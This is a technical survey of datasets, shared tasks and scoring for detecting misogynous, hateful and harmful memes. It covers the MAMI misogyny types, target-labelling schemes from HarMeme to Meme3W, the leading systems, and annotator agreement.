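The average misogynous meme has 1.4 types in the training set and 2.0 in the test set. Fersini and colleagues report the share of memes with each type but do not explain the difference. The test memes may combine more types of misogyny, or the annotators may have assigned types more readily. For the 248 misogynous training memes with no type, the annotators probably agreed that the meme was misogynous but not on which type it was.

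A classifier learns how common each type is as well as what it looks like, so this change causes errors. Suppose a classifier is unsure about a misogynous meme and puts the probability of objectification at 40%. With a threshold of 50%, it answers no. But if only the frequency of objectification had changed between the two sets, the correct probability for a test meme would be 66%:

$$\frac{0.40}{0.60} \times \frac{0.696/0.304}{0.440/0.560} \approx 1.94, \qquad \frac{1.94}{1+1.94} \approx 0.66$$

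The classifier misses this meme, and others like it, unless someone lowers the threshold.

The change also affects F1 directly, in the opposite direction. Objectification applies to 22% of the whole training set and 35% of the whole test set. A detector that finds 70% of objectifying memes and wrongly flags 15% of all other memes would have an F1 for objectification of 0.63 at the training rate and 0.71 at the test rate, even though its error rates are the same in both cases.

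The weights in weighted F1 also shift, but this matters less. Objectification's weight rises from 30% to 35%, while stereotype's falls from 39% to 35%. Shaming and violence together make up only 30% of the weight on the test set, so a system can do badly on both and still get a respectable score.

Mahran, Borella and Perifanos (2022), in *Codec at SemEval-2022 Task 5*, held back a fifth of the training memes for development. The best system in their first round of experiments scored 0.742 for identifying the types of misogyny in those memes, but 0.679 on the test set. Its binary score fell further, from 0.856 to 0.744.

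The proportion of misogynous memes is the same in both sets, so it can't explain the drop in binary classification scores. The test memes themselves must be different. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *SRCB at SemEval-2022 Task 5*, found that the most frequent caption words differ between the sets. When they plotted the memes using features extracted by a model, harmless and misogynous memes were mixed together much more in the test set.

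### Why 0.834 and 0.731 are not comparable

The binary task attracted 65 teams and the type task 41. These are the scores of some of the leading teams:

| Team | Binary task (macro-F1) | Type task (weighted F1) |
|---|---|---|
| SRCB | 0.834 | 0.731 |
| DD-TIG | 0.794 | 0.728 |
| RIT Boston | 0.778 | 0.689 |
| PAIC | 0.755 | 0.731 |
| TIB-VA | 0.734 | 0.731 |
| Median of all teams | 0.679 | 0.680 |

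The scores for the two tasks come from different formulas, so comparing them doesn't show which task is harder. Fersini and colleagues rely on this comparison when they infer from the best scores that the type task is harder, and from the medians that the two tasks are equally hard for half of the systems.

The binary score is the macro-F1 over misogynous and harmless memes. Fersini and colleagues describe the type score as the weighted F1 over the four types. Muti and colleagues report F1 scores of 0.49 for shaming, 0.56 for stereotype, 0.67 for objectification and 0.58 for violence. The weighted average of these is 0.59, but the same system's official score is 0.710.

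The figures agree if each type's F1 is itself an average of two scores, one for memes that have the type and one for memes that do not:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_t n_t \cdot \frac{1}{2}\left(F_1^{\text{present}}(t) + F_1^{\text{absent}}(t)\right)}{\sum_t n_t}$$

Here $n_t$ is the number of test memes with type $t$. For violence, Muti and colleagues' system found about 74 of the 153 memes with that label and wrongly flagged about 28 others. That gives an F1 score of 0.58 for the memes with violence and 0.94 for those without it, which average 0.76. The same calculation for all four types gives a total of 0.71, which matches the official score.

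A system can score well under this formula without distinguishing between the types. A program that never assigns any type would score 0.41, while a program that calls every meme harmless would score 0.33 on the binary task. A program that perfectly separated misogynous from harmless memes, then gave all four types to every misogynous meme, would score 0.77, higher than any team in the competition.

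Suppose a system detected misogynous memes as well as the winner of the binary task, with errors spread evenly over the memes, and assigned all four types to every meme it flagged. It would score about 0.67 on the type task, close to the median of 0.680. The median team did much worse on the binary task, so its system could presumably distinguish the types to some extent, but the type score doesn't measure how well.

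TIB-VA tied with SRCB at classifying types of misogyny despite scoring ten points lower on the binary task, so it was probably better at distinguishing one type from another.

### How the leading systems worked

The system from SRCB, a team at Samsung's research center in Beijing, takes image features from CLIP, which the Queen Mary team also used in the 2021 competition. XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, then predicts the label from the picture alone. Wang and colleagues trained one XGBoost classifier for the binary label and four for the types. They tuned the type classifiers to predict positives more often because every type is rare in the training set. This also suits the test set, where the types are more common.

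Next, they ranked the 1,000 test memes by how confident the picture classifier was that each was misogynous. They kept the classifier's predictions for the top 300. For the next 400, the picture classifier voted together with a text model (BERT) and a model that processes text and image together (UNITER). For the bottom 300, only BERT joined the vote, to catch memes with a harmless picture and a misogynous caption. These cutoffs suit a test set in which half the memes are misogynous, and would need to change for a platform where such memes are rare.

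The last step made the labels from the two tasks consistent, since a meme that isn't misogynous can't have a type of misogyny. If the system classified a meme as not misogynous with high confidence, it removed any types it had predicted. If the binary classification was uncertain but the system had predicted several types, it labeled the meme misogynous.

| Stage | Binary task | Type task |
|---|---|---|
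| Picture classifier alone | 0.776 | 0.711 |
| With extra training memes | 0.795 | not reported |
| With votes from the other models | 0.819 | 0.719 |
| With rules linking the tasks | 0.834 | 0.731 |

The picture classifier alone would have ranked seventh or eighth at identifying types of misogyny. Text-only systems did surprisingly well in the 2021 and Arabic competitions, but here text was less reliable than images. An XGBoost classifier that used only CLIP's text features scored 0.901 on the binary labels of the development memes but 0.654 on those of the test memes. With only image features, the score fell much less, from 0.852 to 0.776. Muti and colleagues also got a better binary score from images alone (0.703) than from text alone (0.656). One likely reason is the change in vocabulary that Wang and colleagues found.

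The text classifier had better development scores, so Wang and colleagues seem to have chosen the picture classifier because of its test results. If so, the winning score is somewhat inflated. RIT Boston used the test set more directly. According to Fersini and colleagues, the team rated some of the test memes by hand and added them to its training data.

*TIB-VA at SemEval-2022 Task 5* (Hakimov, Cheema and Ewerth, 2022) describes a simpler system that takes image and text features from CLIP and combines them with an LSTM, a neural network that processes a sequence one item at a time. The system matched SRCB's type score without an ensemble of separate classifiers. PAIC, which also scored 0.731, did not describe its approach to the organizers.

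### Errors by type

Fersini and colleagues counted how many teams got each test meme wrong. These are the errors that at least 21 of the 41 teams made:

| Type | Memes with the type that teams missed | Memes without the type that teams flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Shaming | 59 of 146 (40%) | 44 of 854 (5%) |
| Violence | 65 of 153 (42%) | 6 of 847 (1%) |
| Stereotype | 94 of 350 (27%) | 190 of 650 (29%) |
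| Objectification | 65 of 348 (19%) | 205 of 652 (31%) |

The systems mostly missed shaming and violence and over-predicted stereotype and objectification. The percentages here for stereotype and objectification differ from the published ones, which use the wrong denominators. For example, Fersini and colleagues divide the 190 memes wrongly flagged as stereotype by the 350 memes that have stereotypes rather than by the number that don't, which gives 54% instead of 29%.

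They may have swapped the two columns instead, in which case systems mostly missed these types too. That seems less likely, because the examples they describe are harmless memes that systems flagged, and the binary task has many errors of the same kind.

In the binary task, at least half of the teams flagged 220 of the 500 harmless memes as misogynous and missed only 46 of the 500 misogynous ones. Fersini and colleagues describe the systems as favoring recall in one passage and precision in another, but their counts show that the systems favored recall. Muti and colleagues' best binary system did too. It found 89% of the misogynous memes, but about a third of the memes it flagged were harmless.

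Certain words and pictures probably cause many of these false alarms. At least three quarters of the teams flagged the same 109 harmless memes. Of these, 38% have words or phrases such as "kitchen", "dishwasher" or "make me a sandwich", and 31% show close-ups of women. The 109 also include some memes with feminist messages and seven that look misogynous at first but include a detail that reverses the meaning.

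Stereotype errors follow the same pattern. The most common false alarm is a meme about men in the kitchen, apparently because systems have learned to associate kitchens with stereotypes about women, even when the meme is about men. For objectification, Fersini and colleagues found no single kind of meme that caused most of the false alarms.

The missed attacks often depend on image and text together. Many of the missed violence memes pair a picture of a bruised woman with a neutral caption, or a picture of men standing around with a caption endorsing beating women. Most of the missed shaming memes are about weight, and many mock a woman by comparing her with a thinner ideal, without an explicit insult.

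When Muti and colleagues' system labeled a meme as violent, it was right 73% of the time, but it found only 48% of the violent memes, barely more than the 46% of shaming memes it found. These results only partly support their claim that violence is easier to identify because it is more explicit.

In *RubCSG at SemEval-2022 Task 5*, Yu, Boenninghoff and colleagues (2022) tried to compensate for the shortage of examples of rare types by giving those types more weight in training. They weighted errors on violence about three times as heavily as errors on stereotype. Their system scored 0.709 on identifying types of misogyny.

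Some of the apparent errors may be problems with the labels. Benevolent sexism is praise that ties women to traditional roles, such as a compliment on being a good housewife. Fersini and colleagues say that their annotators did not count some such memes as stereotypes, although many systems did. Muti and colleagues found that their system often made the opposite error, missing a stereotype because the meme was a compliment. The annotators therefore seem to have labeled some compliments as stereotypes and not others, so systems can't learn a consistent rule from the labels.

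### Later work with the type labels

Gavit, Mazumder and colleagues (2025), in *On VLMs for Diverse Tasks in Multimodal Meme Classification*, tested four open vision-language models on both MAMI tasks: LLaVA, Qwen, LLaMA and InstructBLIP. They tried prompts with and without examples and step-by-step reasoning, then fine-tuned the models with LoRA, a cheap method that trains a small set of added weights. They also had the models describe each meme and trained smaller text models on the descriptions. The table shows the best weighted F1 for each approach, converted to a scale from 0 to 1:

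| Approach | Misogynous or not | Types |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | 0.777 | 0.389 |
| Fine-tuned vision-language model | 0.642 | 0.278 |
| Text model trained on descriptions | 0.795 | 0.585 |
| Earlier specialized model, for reference | 0.874 | 0.731 |

The best type score is almost 15 points below the earlier model's, but part of the gap may come from how the scores were calculated. If Gavit and colleagues used the ordinary weighted F1, which ignores memes without a type, their score should be compared with 0.59 for Muti and colleagues' system, rather than 0.710. The text model would then be about as good as a strong entry from 2022.

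Oddly, fine-tuning also gave worse results than prompts alone. Gavit and colleagues attribute this to LoRA changing too few of the weights. Qwen3-VL-8B improved a lot with training on the Arabic memes, so the low scores here may be due more to this particular setup than to fine-tuning itself. Gavit and colleagues also left out larger and commercial models, which might do much better.

Other researchers have used the types without measuring how well a model identifies them. *MEMEWEAVER* (2026) merges them into one binary label, counting a meme as misogynous if it has any type. Taken literally, this rule would relabel the 248 misogynous training memes without a type as non-misogynous, although the reported dataset is still half misogynous. *Read as You See* (2025) includes descriptions of body shaming, objectification and violence in a model's prompt, but has the model decide only whether the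 meme is misogynous. Mei and colleagues keep the types as separate labels and add "benign" as a fifth answer.

Two projects have changed MAMI's scheme. *What is Beneath Misogyny* (2025) presents a new dataset of 2,130 memes that divides stereotypes into four themes: kitchen, leadership, working and shopping. These themes could help show whether a detector recognizes stereotypes in general or only those about kitchens. *Detecting Offensive Memes with Social Biases in Singapore Context* (2025) combines MAMI with other meme datasets. Because the combined memes don't all have the same target, it labels the victims of MAMI's misogynous memes as women and records MAMI's four types of misogyny as methods of attack.

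## Labels for who is harmed: from social group to named target

A meme that calls a senator a crook isn't hateful under the Hateful Memes definition, but it might still harm her career. In 2021 researchers began to build datasets around this broader kind of harm. Their annotators could label the target as a politician, a company or the general public, as well as a religious or ethnic group.

The first of these datasets labeled only the type of target, such as "individual". Later ones name the target, and the most detailed, Meme3W (August 2026), also marks where the target appears in the caption and the picture. In *HarmTrace* (2026), Li, Zhang and colleagues report that even the best general-purpose model they tested on Meme3W described the target completely and correctly for only 47.95% of the harmful memes.

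### Harmful but not hateful

*Detecting Harmful Memes and Their Targets* (Pramanick, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) defines a harmful meme as one that could harm an individual, an organization, a community or society. Harm includes mental abuse, defamation, emotional disturbance and damage to someone's public image. This definition covers every hateful meme and many memes that are not hateful. One example in the paper compares news organizations such as CNN and ABC to China to suggest that these organizations censor the news. The meme doesn't attack anyone's race or religion, but it could damage the companies' reputations.

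A hypothetical meme from 2020 shows a mayor at a crowded party with the caption "Stay home, save lives," making the mayor look like a hypocrite. In the WOAH 2021 scheme, this meme would get only empty labels. Pramanick and colleagues' annotators would probably call it partially harmful, with an individual as the target. If the caption instead blamed the mayor's religion for spreading the virus, the WOAH label would become "religion", but the harm label for the target would still be "individual", so a reader couldn't tell from the target label that the attack was about religion.

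The HarMeme dataset has 3,544 memes about COVID-19. Most came from Google Image Search, with keywords such as "Wuhan Virus Memes" and "Trump Not Wearing Mask Memes", and the rest from public Instagram groups. These are memes that people posted, unlike the rebuilt ones in Hateful Memes. The researchers left out memes with cartoons because they considered cartoons hard for software to analyze.

An annotator saw one meme at a time and rated it very harmful, partially harmful or harmless. For a harmful meme, the annotator then chose one of four targets:

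- **Individual:** a person, usually a celebrity.
- **Organization:** a group with a particular purpose, such as a company, a government department or a political party.
- **Community:** people who share a religion, country of origin, gender identity, ideology or similar trait, or simply a village or an online forum.
- **Society:** the general public, which a meme harms if it promotes conspiracies or hate crimes.

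Three annotators rated each meme. If a meme harmed several targets, they had to use their own judgment to pick one. The definition of "society" makes some of these choices awkward. For example, a meme that encourages violence against Muslims attacks a community, but under the guidelines it also harms society because it promotes a hate crime.

Later that year, *MOMENTA* (Pramanick, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) added Harm-P, a set of 3,552 memes about US politics, and renamed the COVID-19 memes Harm-C. The annotators followed the same procedure.

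| Label | Harm-C (COVID-19) | Harm-P (US politics) |
|---|---|---|
| Very harmful | 213 | 258 |
| Partially harmful | 1,036 | 1,487 |
| Harmless | 2,295 | 1,807 |
| Target: individual | 582 | 963 |
| Target: organization | 75 | 536 |
| Target: community | 327 | 125 |
| Target: society | 265 | 82 |

The four target counts for Harm-P add up to 1,706, but 1,745 of its memes are harmful, so 39 harmful memes seem to have no target. Pramanick and colleagues don't explain why.

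Communities are the target of only 7% of the harmful politics memes with a target label. Most attacks on protected groups would fall under the community label, so Harm-P probably contains few of them.

### Scores for harm and target

A system for these datasets has two jobs: decide whether a meme is harmful, and choose one of the four targets for a harmful meme. MOMENTA is also the name of the system that Pramanick and colleagues built for this. It combines CLIP's features for the whole picture and caption with features of the faces and objects in the picture, and with the names that Google's image software associates with it, such as "Joe Biden". These are the shares of correct answers, with "very" and "partially" harmful merged into one class:

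| Task | Most common answer | Best other model | MOMENTA | People | MOMENTA's macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm-C, harmful or not | 64.8% | 81.4% | 83.8% | 90.7% | 0.828 |
| Harm-C, target | 46.6% | 75.8% | 78.0% | 87.6% | 0.697 |
| Harm-P, harmful or not | 51.3% | 87.3% | 89.8% | 94.4% | 0.883 |
| Harm-P, target | 56.5% | 77.3% | 78.5% | 90.6% | 0.688 |

MOMENTA is five to seven points behind people at detecting harm and ten to twelve points behind at identifying the target. It has more trouble distinguishing "very", "partially" and "not" harmful memes, with a macro-F1 of 0.547 on Harm-C. People reach only 0.651 on the same task, so the boundary between the two harmful levels isn't clear to them either.

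The target score seems to cover only harmful memes. The best model before MOMENTA, a version of Visual BERT, scored 75.81% on Harm-C, which matches 94 correct answers on the 124 harmful test memes. Scoring only harmful memes avoids the main problem with the WOAH 2021 score, which a system could raise by recognizing harmless memes. But it also makes the task easier than real moderation, where a system must first detect that a meme is harmful.

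The macro-F1 scores for the target are rough, because Harm-C has only 7 harmful test memes about organizations and Harm-P only 8 about society.

Models can also label the target correctly for the wrong reason. Pramanick and colleagues found that Visual BERT had classified a harmless meme as very harmful because Donald Trump's face was in it. Many memes in the dataset show Trump, and most of those are very harmful and target an individual, so a model that has learned this pattern can predict "very harmful, individual" whenever he appears.

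Such shortcuts should fail when the topic changes, and scores do fall. On the COVID-19 memes, MOMENTA's macro-F1 for harm is 0.828 when it trains on COVID-19 memes and 0.763 when it trains on politics memes. Its macro-F1 for the target falls further, from 0.697 to 0.583. On the politics memes, training on COVID-19 memes instead of politics memes lowers the harm score by 8 points and the target score by 10. The different mix of targets must account for some of this, since organizations are 31% of the targets in the politics memes (Harm-P) and 6% in the COVID-19 memes (Harm-C).

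### From "individual" to a name

The label "individual" doesn't tell a moderator whether a political meme attacks Joe Biden or Donald Trump. In *DISARM*, Sharma, Akhtar and colleagues (2022) therefore had annotators look at each harmful meme in Harm-P and name the people, organizations and communities it harms. They call the resulting dataset Ext-Harm-P.

Annotators first worked out what the meme meant, looking up the background if necessary, then listed everyone it refers to. In one example the list is Bill Clinton, Hillary Clinton, the White House, Donald Trump and "Democrat". The meme accuses the Clintons and the Democrats of getting relatives appointed to government positions, so the annotators marked those three as harmed and marked the White House and Trump as mentioned harmlessly. Under the HarMeme scheme they would have had to choose between "individual" and "organization".

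The system's task also differs, because it receives a meme and one name and must decide whether the meme harms that entity. The dataset has 4,446 such pairs, and the answer is yes for 1,594 of them. Software chose the "no" pairs for training by taking two names that annotators had not marked as harmed and that closely resembled words in the caption. Annotators checked the test set pairs by hand.

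The yes-or-no format means that a system can judge a name it has never seen, at least in principle. Sharma and colleagues tested their own system, DISARM, on three sets of pairs:

| Names in the test pairs | Harmed | Not harmed | DISARM's macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 316 | 296 | 0.785 |
| Never seen as harmed in training | 27 | 94 | 0.650 |
| Never seen in training at all | 16 | 76 | 0.641 |

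On completely new names, DISARM identified about 11 of the 16 harmed entities, but about two thirds of its positive predictions were wrong. The other results are harder to interpret because some of them are inconsistent with each other. For names seen in training, DISARM's published recall on each class implies an accuracy of about 84%, but the published accuracy is 78%.

New names matter a lot here because the familiar ones are so unevenly represented. The most common harmed individuals are Joe Biden (333 references), Donald Trump (285) and Barack Obama (142), while the most common harmed community is Mexicans, with 11. A detector could do well on this dataset without learning much about attacks on ethnic or religious groups, because the dataset has so few examples of them to train or test on.

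### Heroes, villains and victims

In the example about the Clintons, DISARM's labels mark both Donald Trump and the White House as "not harmed", without recording whether the meme praises Trump, pities him or just mentions him. In *Findings of the CONSTRAINT 2022 Shared Task*, Sharma, Suresh and colleagues (2022) relabeled almost all of the HarMeme and Harm-P memes to add this information, and called the result HVVMemes.

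Annotators saw each meme with a list of names that software had found in it. They could add to the list, for instance with a person who appears only in the picture. They labelled each name as hero, villain, victim or other, according to the view of the meme's author, not their own. They labelled unclear cases "other".

| Role | COVID-19 memes | Politics memes | Share of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 200 | 288 | 5% |
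| Villain | 747 | 1,641 | 24% |
| Victim | 407 | 544 | 9% |
| Other | 3,065 | 3,242 | 62% |

In HVVMemes, "victim" means almost the opposite of what it means in DISARM. Sharma and colleagues describe a meme that accuses the Republican Party of ignoring the poor, minorities and women. The meme's author sees the party as the villain and those groups as its victims. But the meme could damage the party's reputation, so in DISARM's terms the party is the victim. The villain label is therefore the better starting point for finding attacks in HVVMemes.

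In the competition, a system received a meme and a list of names and had to assign each name a role. It didn't have to find the names or decide whether the meme was harmful. Nine teams submitted results, and the best had a macro-F1 of 0.587. The winning system combined several text and image models and recognized celebrities' faces. The third-ranked system used only text and scored 0.552.

The test set has 1,084 names, of which 667 are "other" and only 49 are heroes. A program that labeled every name "other" would have a macro-F1 of about 0.19. The two lowest-ranked systems scored 0.24, which is not much better.

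### Hate and stance in PrideMM

PrideMM goes back to hate but borrows three of HarMeme's target types. *MemeCLIP*, the paper that introduced it, describes 5,063 images with text about the LGBTQ+ movement. According to *Learn Before You Judge* (2026), they come from Facebook, Twitter and Reddit. The annotators' answers give each image labels on up to four questions, which *MemeCLIP* (2024) treats as separate tasks for a system:

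| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Is it hateful? | No hate, hate |
| Whom does the hate target? | Undirected, individual, community, organization |
| What is its stance on the movement? | Neutral, support, oppose |
| Is it meant to be funny? | No humor, humor |

A single label can't separate hate from stance. A meme that politely argues against a company's Pride advertising opposes the movement but may not be hateful, while a meme that supports the movement could contain a hateful attack on a religious group that opposes it. The second meme's target label would be "community", and a reader who saw only "hate" and "community" might well assume that the meme attacked LGBTQ+ people. The stance label makes this mistake less likely, although it doesn't identify which community the meme attacks.

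"Undirected" has no close equivalent in HarMeme. It presumably covers hateful memes with no specific target, whereas HarMeme treats "society" as a target.

### Meme3W: category, name, words and place

Meme3W combines a group label, a name and two kinds of evidence. Li and colleagues took 10,662 memes from Hateful Memes, MAMI, PrideMM and Harm-C, of which 4,418 are harmful. For each harmful meme, annotators recorded the following:

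- **Target category:** group background (such as race, nationality or immigration status), religion and caste, gender (including sexual orientation), or health condition.
- **Target entity:** the person or group under attack, such as "Muslims".
- **Text mention:** the exact words in the caption that refer to the target, if there are any.
- **Visual region:** one or more boxes drawn around the target, if the target is in the picture.

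The "3W" in Meme3W stands for what type of target the meme attacks, who that target is and where it appears. Meme3W has no field for the form of the attack, so it would not distinguish a joke about immigrants from a call to expel them.

Three models (Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5-397B) first generated a full set of answers for each meme. Two annotators then worked separately. They saw the models' answers in random order, without the models' names, and could change anything. A third annotator helped settle disagreements.

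Showing annotators labels proposed by models could favor those models, since an annotator may leave a doubtful label unchanged. Gemini 3 Flash, which made proposals, got the best score of any general-purpose model, but GPT-5.2, which also made them, scored much lower than several models that had no part in the labeling. Li and colleagues also had people label 200 memes without seeing any proposals, and the models ranked in the same order on those memes.

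Most of the harmful memes in Meme3W come from one of its four sources, Hateful Memes, the 2020 dataset of rebuilt memes. Li and colleagues kept 3,548 harmful memes from it, and the other three datasets together supply only 870, or about 20% of the harmful memes.

Meme3W defines harm much more narrowly than HarMeme does. Its definition leaves out general criticism and attacks on criminals or terrorists, and none of its four categories obviously covers attacks on politicians as politicians. Annotators excluded memes they couldn't assign to a category and memes that attack several categories independently. The hypocritical mayor might be included under "health condition", which covers public-health measures and health policy, but a meme calling a senator a crook would be excluded. "Harmful" in Meme3W therefore means something close to "hateful" in the 2020 dataset.

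### Joint Record Accuracy

Li and colleagues wanted to know how often a model gets everything right about a harmful meme, so they introduced Joint Record Accuracy (JRA). It gives a model one point for a harmful meme if the model calls it harmful and all four target fields are correct, and zero otherwise:

$$\text{JRA} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i \in H} L_i \times C_i \times E_i \times T_i \times V_i$$

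$H$ is the set of harmful test memes, $|H|$ is the number of memes in it (438), and each of the other letters is 1 if the model passes and 0 if it fails. The harm label ($L$) and the category ($C$) must match exactly. For the entity ($E$) and the text mention ($T$), the overlap between the model's words and the correct words must have an F1 of at least 0.7. Spelling variants don't count as errors, so "Muslims" and "Muslim people" are the same entity, but "women" and "Black women" are not.

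For the visual region ($V$), the model's box and the correct box must have an intersection over union of at least 0.5. This is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If a target is absent from the caption or the picture, the model must leave the corresponding field empty.

Take the earlier meme of the man in a wheelchair, and suppose that its caption doesn't mention disabled people. The correct record has the category "health condition", the entity "wheelchair users", no text mention and a box around the man. Suppose the correct box is 200 units wide and 400 high. A model fills in the first three fields correctly, but its box covers only the man's head and chest, the top 180 units. The intersection over union is

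$$\frac{200 \times 180}{200 \times 400} = 0.45$$

and the model gets zero for the meme, the same as if it had called the meme harmless.

Requiring several correct answers at once lowers a score quickly. If a model gets each of the four target fields right 85% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all four right for

$$0.85^4 \approx 0.52$$

or about 52% of memes. With a harm label that is also right 85% of the time, the figure falls to 44%. A low JRA can therefore come from fields that each look fairly good.

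Errors on the four fields are far from independent and tend to fall on the same memes. Gemini 3 Flash scored 80% on category, 73% on entity, 63% on text mention and 66% on visual region. If the errors were independent, its JRA would be about 24%, the product of these scores, but it was 47.95%. The estimate is rough because the entity and text scores give partial credit. If a model wrongly classifies a meme as harmless, it leaves every field empty and so fails on both category and entity. If it picks the wrong person, the text mention and visual region are likely to be wrong as well.

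### The gap between detecting harm and describing the target

Li and colleagues compare each model's JRA with its accuracy at telling harmful memes from harmless ones. For Gemini 3 Flash the two figures are 47.95% and 74.88%. But they cover different memes: the accuracy is for all 1,063 test memes, and the JRA is for the 438 harmful ones. A fairer comparison is with the share of harmful memes that the model flagged. Li and colleagues don't report this, but the accuracy and F1 scores imply the estimates in the third column, assuming that F1 is for the harmful class:

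| Model | Accuracy, all memes | Harmful memes flagged | Category right | JRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.88% | about 85% | 79.91% | 47.95% |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | 73.38% | about 84% | 74.89% | 44.75% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 78.27% | about 83% | 76.26% | 38.81% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 75.82% | about 86% | 75.11% | 38.13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.92% | about 65% | 62.56% | 28.31% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.75% | about 71% | 60.05% | 17.58% |

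The real gap for Gemini 3 Flash is therefore larger than the published one. It flagged about 85% of the harmful memes and described the target completely for 48%, so it got some part of the target wrong in more than 40% of the memes it flagged.

The six models' accuracy scores are within five points of one another, but their JRA scores span thirty points. Someone comparing Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL-8B by accuracy alone would see a difference of about one point. Training can close much of the JRA gap. Qwen3-VL-8B reached a JRA of 52.51% when trained with HarmTrace, Li and colleagues' own method. They didn't test the most capable models of mid-2026, so the best general-purpose score could already be higher.

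JRA ignores harmless memes, so a model could call every meme harmful without lowering its score. Gemini 3 Flash seems to have wrongly flagged about a third of the harmless memes, and GPT-5.2 about a sixth. GPT-5.2 flags memes less readily, which limits its JRA because harmful memes it doesn't flag earn no credit. This might be an advantage for a platform worried about removing innocent posts.

When Li and colleagues raised the required box overlap from 0.5 to 0.8, the JRA of the model trained with HarmTrace fell only from 52.51% to 50.00%. A model that gets the other fields right and finds the target in the picture usually draws an accurate box around it.

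In more serious errors, the trained model picks the wrong target. One meme's caption mentions a man and insults the woman in the picture by calling her a "dishwasher". The model correctly classified the meme as harmful and its category as "gender", but it labeled the man as the target. This mistake would not have been visible from the category label alone, since the label is the same for attacks on men and on women. In another meme, the caption attacks a girl who isn't in the picture, but the model labeled the Black man in the picture as the target.

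Performance also varies by category. The same trained model got the full record right for 62% of attacks on religion and caste but 27% of attacks on health condition. One reason may be that the health category mixes attacks on disabled people with memes about vaccines and public-health policy.

### Why the labels cannot simply be merged

Most of these datasets have only a few thousand harmful memes each, so it is tempting to combine them. But "target" means something different in almost every scheme. Imagine a meme that shows a Muslim congresswoman in a headscarf, with a caption telling her to leave the country. These are the labels that annotators would probably give it under each scheme, setting aside the topics the datasets cover:

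| Scheme | Probable target label |
|---|---|
| WOAH 2021 | Religion, perhaps with nationality or sex |
| HarMeme and Harm-P | Individual |
| Ext-Harm-P (DISARM) | Her name as harmed, perhaps with "Muslims" |
| HVVMemes | Her name, as a villain |
| PrideMM | Individual |
| Meme3W | Religion and caste, with an entity, any words for it in the caption and a box around her |

All of these labels could be correct, but no simple rule converts one into another. Readers can't infer from "individual" that the attack was about religion, or from "religion" that it was aimed at one woman. HarMeme's "community" includes Muslims, women, villages and online forums, so someone would have to look at each meme again to assign it a protected category.

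The yes-or-no labels conflict as well. The meme that calls a senator a crook is a negative example in Hateful Memes and could be a positive one in Harm-P, so a model trained on both could receive opposite labels for the same kind of meme. The labels also conflict for attacks on terrorists. The HarMeme guidelines explicitly include terrorist groups among the communities a meme can harm, while Hateful Memes and Meme3W don't count attacks on them.

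Researchers sometimes overlook these differences. *MemeTAG* (2026), which tests a meme classifier on several datasets, describes the Harm-C labels as "hateful" and "non-hateful". Taken literally, this would count every damaging joke about Donald Trump's handling of the pandemic as hate speech, and a model that correctly finds no hate in such a joke would be marked wrong. Li and colleagues write in an overview of their sources that MAMI has labels for the target category, but its four types are forms of attack, and the target is always women.

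Li and colleagues had people relabel the harmful memes in their dataset under a single set of rules instead of converting the old target labels. Each meme had two annotators, and often a third. The new labels were consistent, but they had to leave out memes that didn't fit the new categories, including attacks on several groups at once, which the WOAH scheme allows.

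## How far annotators agree on finer labels

Across the datasets, annotators agree fairly well on whom a meme attacks but less well on the type of attack. The two annotators who reviewed each Meme3W meme nearly always chose the same target category. The three who labeled each MAMI meme often disagreed about the type of misogyny, and sometimes about whether the meme was misogynous at all. A model can't learn a consistent rule from inconsistent labels, and a test set that contains them counts some reasonable answers as errors.

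### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is the share of memes on which two annotators give the same answer, but some of that agreement is luck. Suppose two people sort 100 memes. Both call the same 30 hateful and the same 50 harmless, and they split on the other 20, with each person calling 10 of those hateful. They agree on 80% of the memes. Each calls 40% hateful, so if they had answered at random at that rate, they would still have agreed on 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 52%. Cohen's kappa is the agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most they could have achieved beyond chance:

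$$\kappa = \frac{0.80 - 0.52}{1 - 0.52} \approx 0.58$$

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

Suppose the same two annotators also mark which memes call for a group's exclusion, and again agree on 80 of the 100. Each marks 15 memes, but only 5 are the same. Because both answer "no" most of the time, chance agreement is 74.5% and kappa is only 0.22. The low score is fair, since when one annotator marks a meme, the other does too only a third of the time. Most finer labels are rare, so they tend to have lower kappas than a yes-or-no label with the same raw agreement.

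Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more annotators, who can differ from meme to meme. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It allows for missing answers and can treat some disagreements as smaller than others.

When annotators can tick several labels, kappa or alpha can use the MASI distance to give partial credit for overlapping choices. MASI divides the number of labels both annotators ticked by the number that either ticked. It then multiplies the result by 2/3 if only one annotator ticked a label the other didn't, or by 1/3 if both did. For example, if one annotator ticks stereotype and another ticks stereotype and violence, they share one label of two, so MASI is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The MASI distance is 1 minus this, or 2/3.

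### Agreement within each dataset

These are the published figures, rounded to two decimals:

| Dataset | Annotators | Measure | Hateful, misogynous or harmful | Target | Form of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAMI | Crowdworkers | Fleiss' kappa, with MASI for type | 0.58 | – | 0.34 |
| WOAH 2021 | Professional moderators | Krippendorff's alpha | – | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| AHA-Memes | Trained native speakers | Cohen's kappa, averaged | 0.91 | – | 0.75 |
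| HarMeme | Linguists and language-technology researchers | Cohen's kappa, averaged | 0.70 | 0.80 | – |
| Meme3W | Graduate students editing model suggestions | Cohen's kappa | – | 0.91 | – |

Fersini and colleagues conclude that people find it quite simple to decide whether a meme is misogynous but quite hard to name the type. Annotators still disagreed often on the simpler decision. If they called about half of the memes misogynous, a kappa of 0.58 means that two annotators agreed on about 79% of memes. With three annotators per meme, that level of agreement implies that about 32% of memes were split two to one, so those yes-or-no labels in MAMI probably depended on one person's vote.

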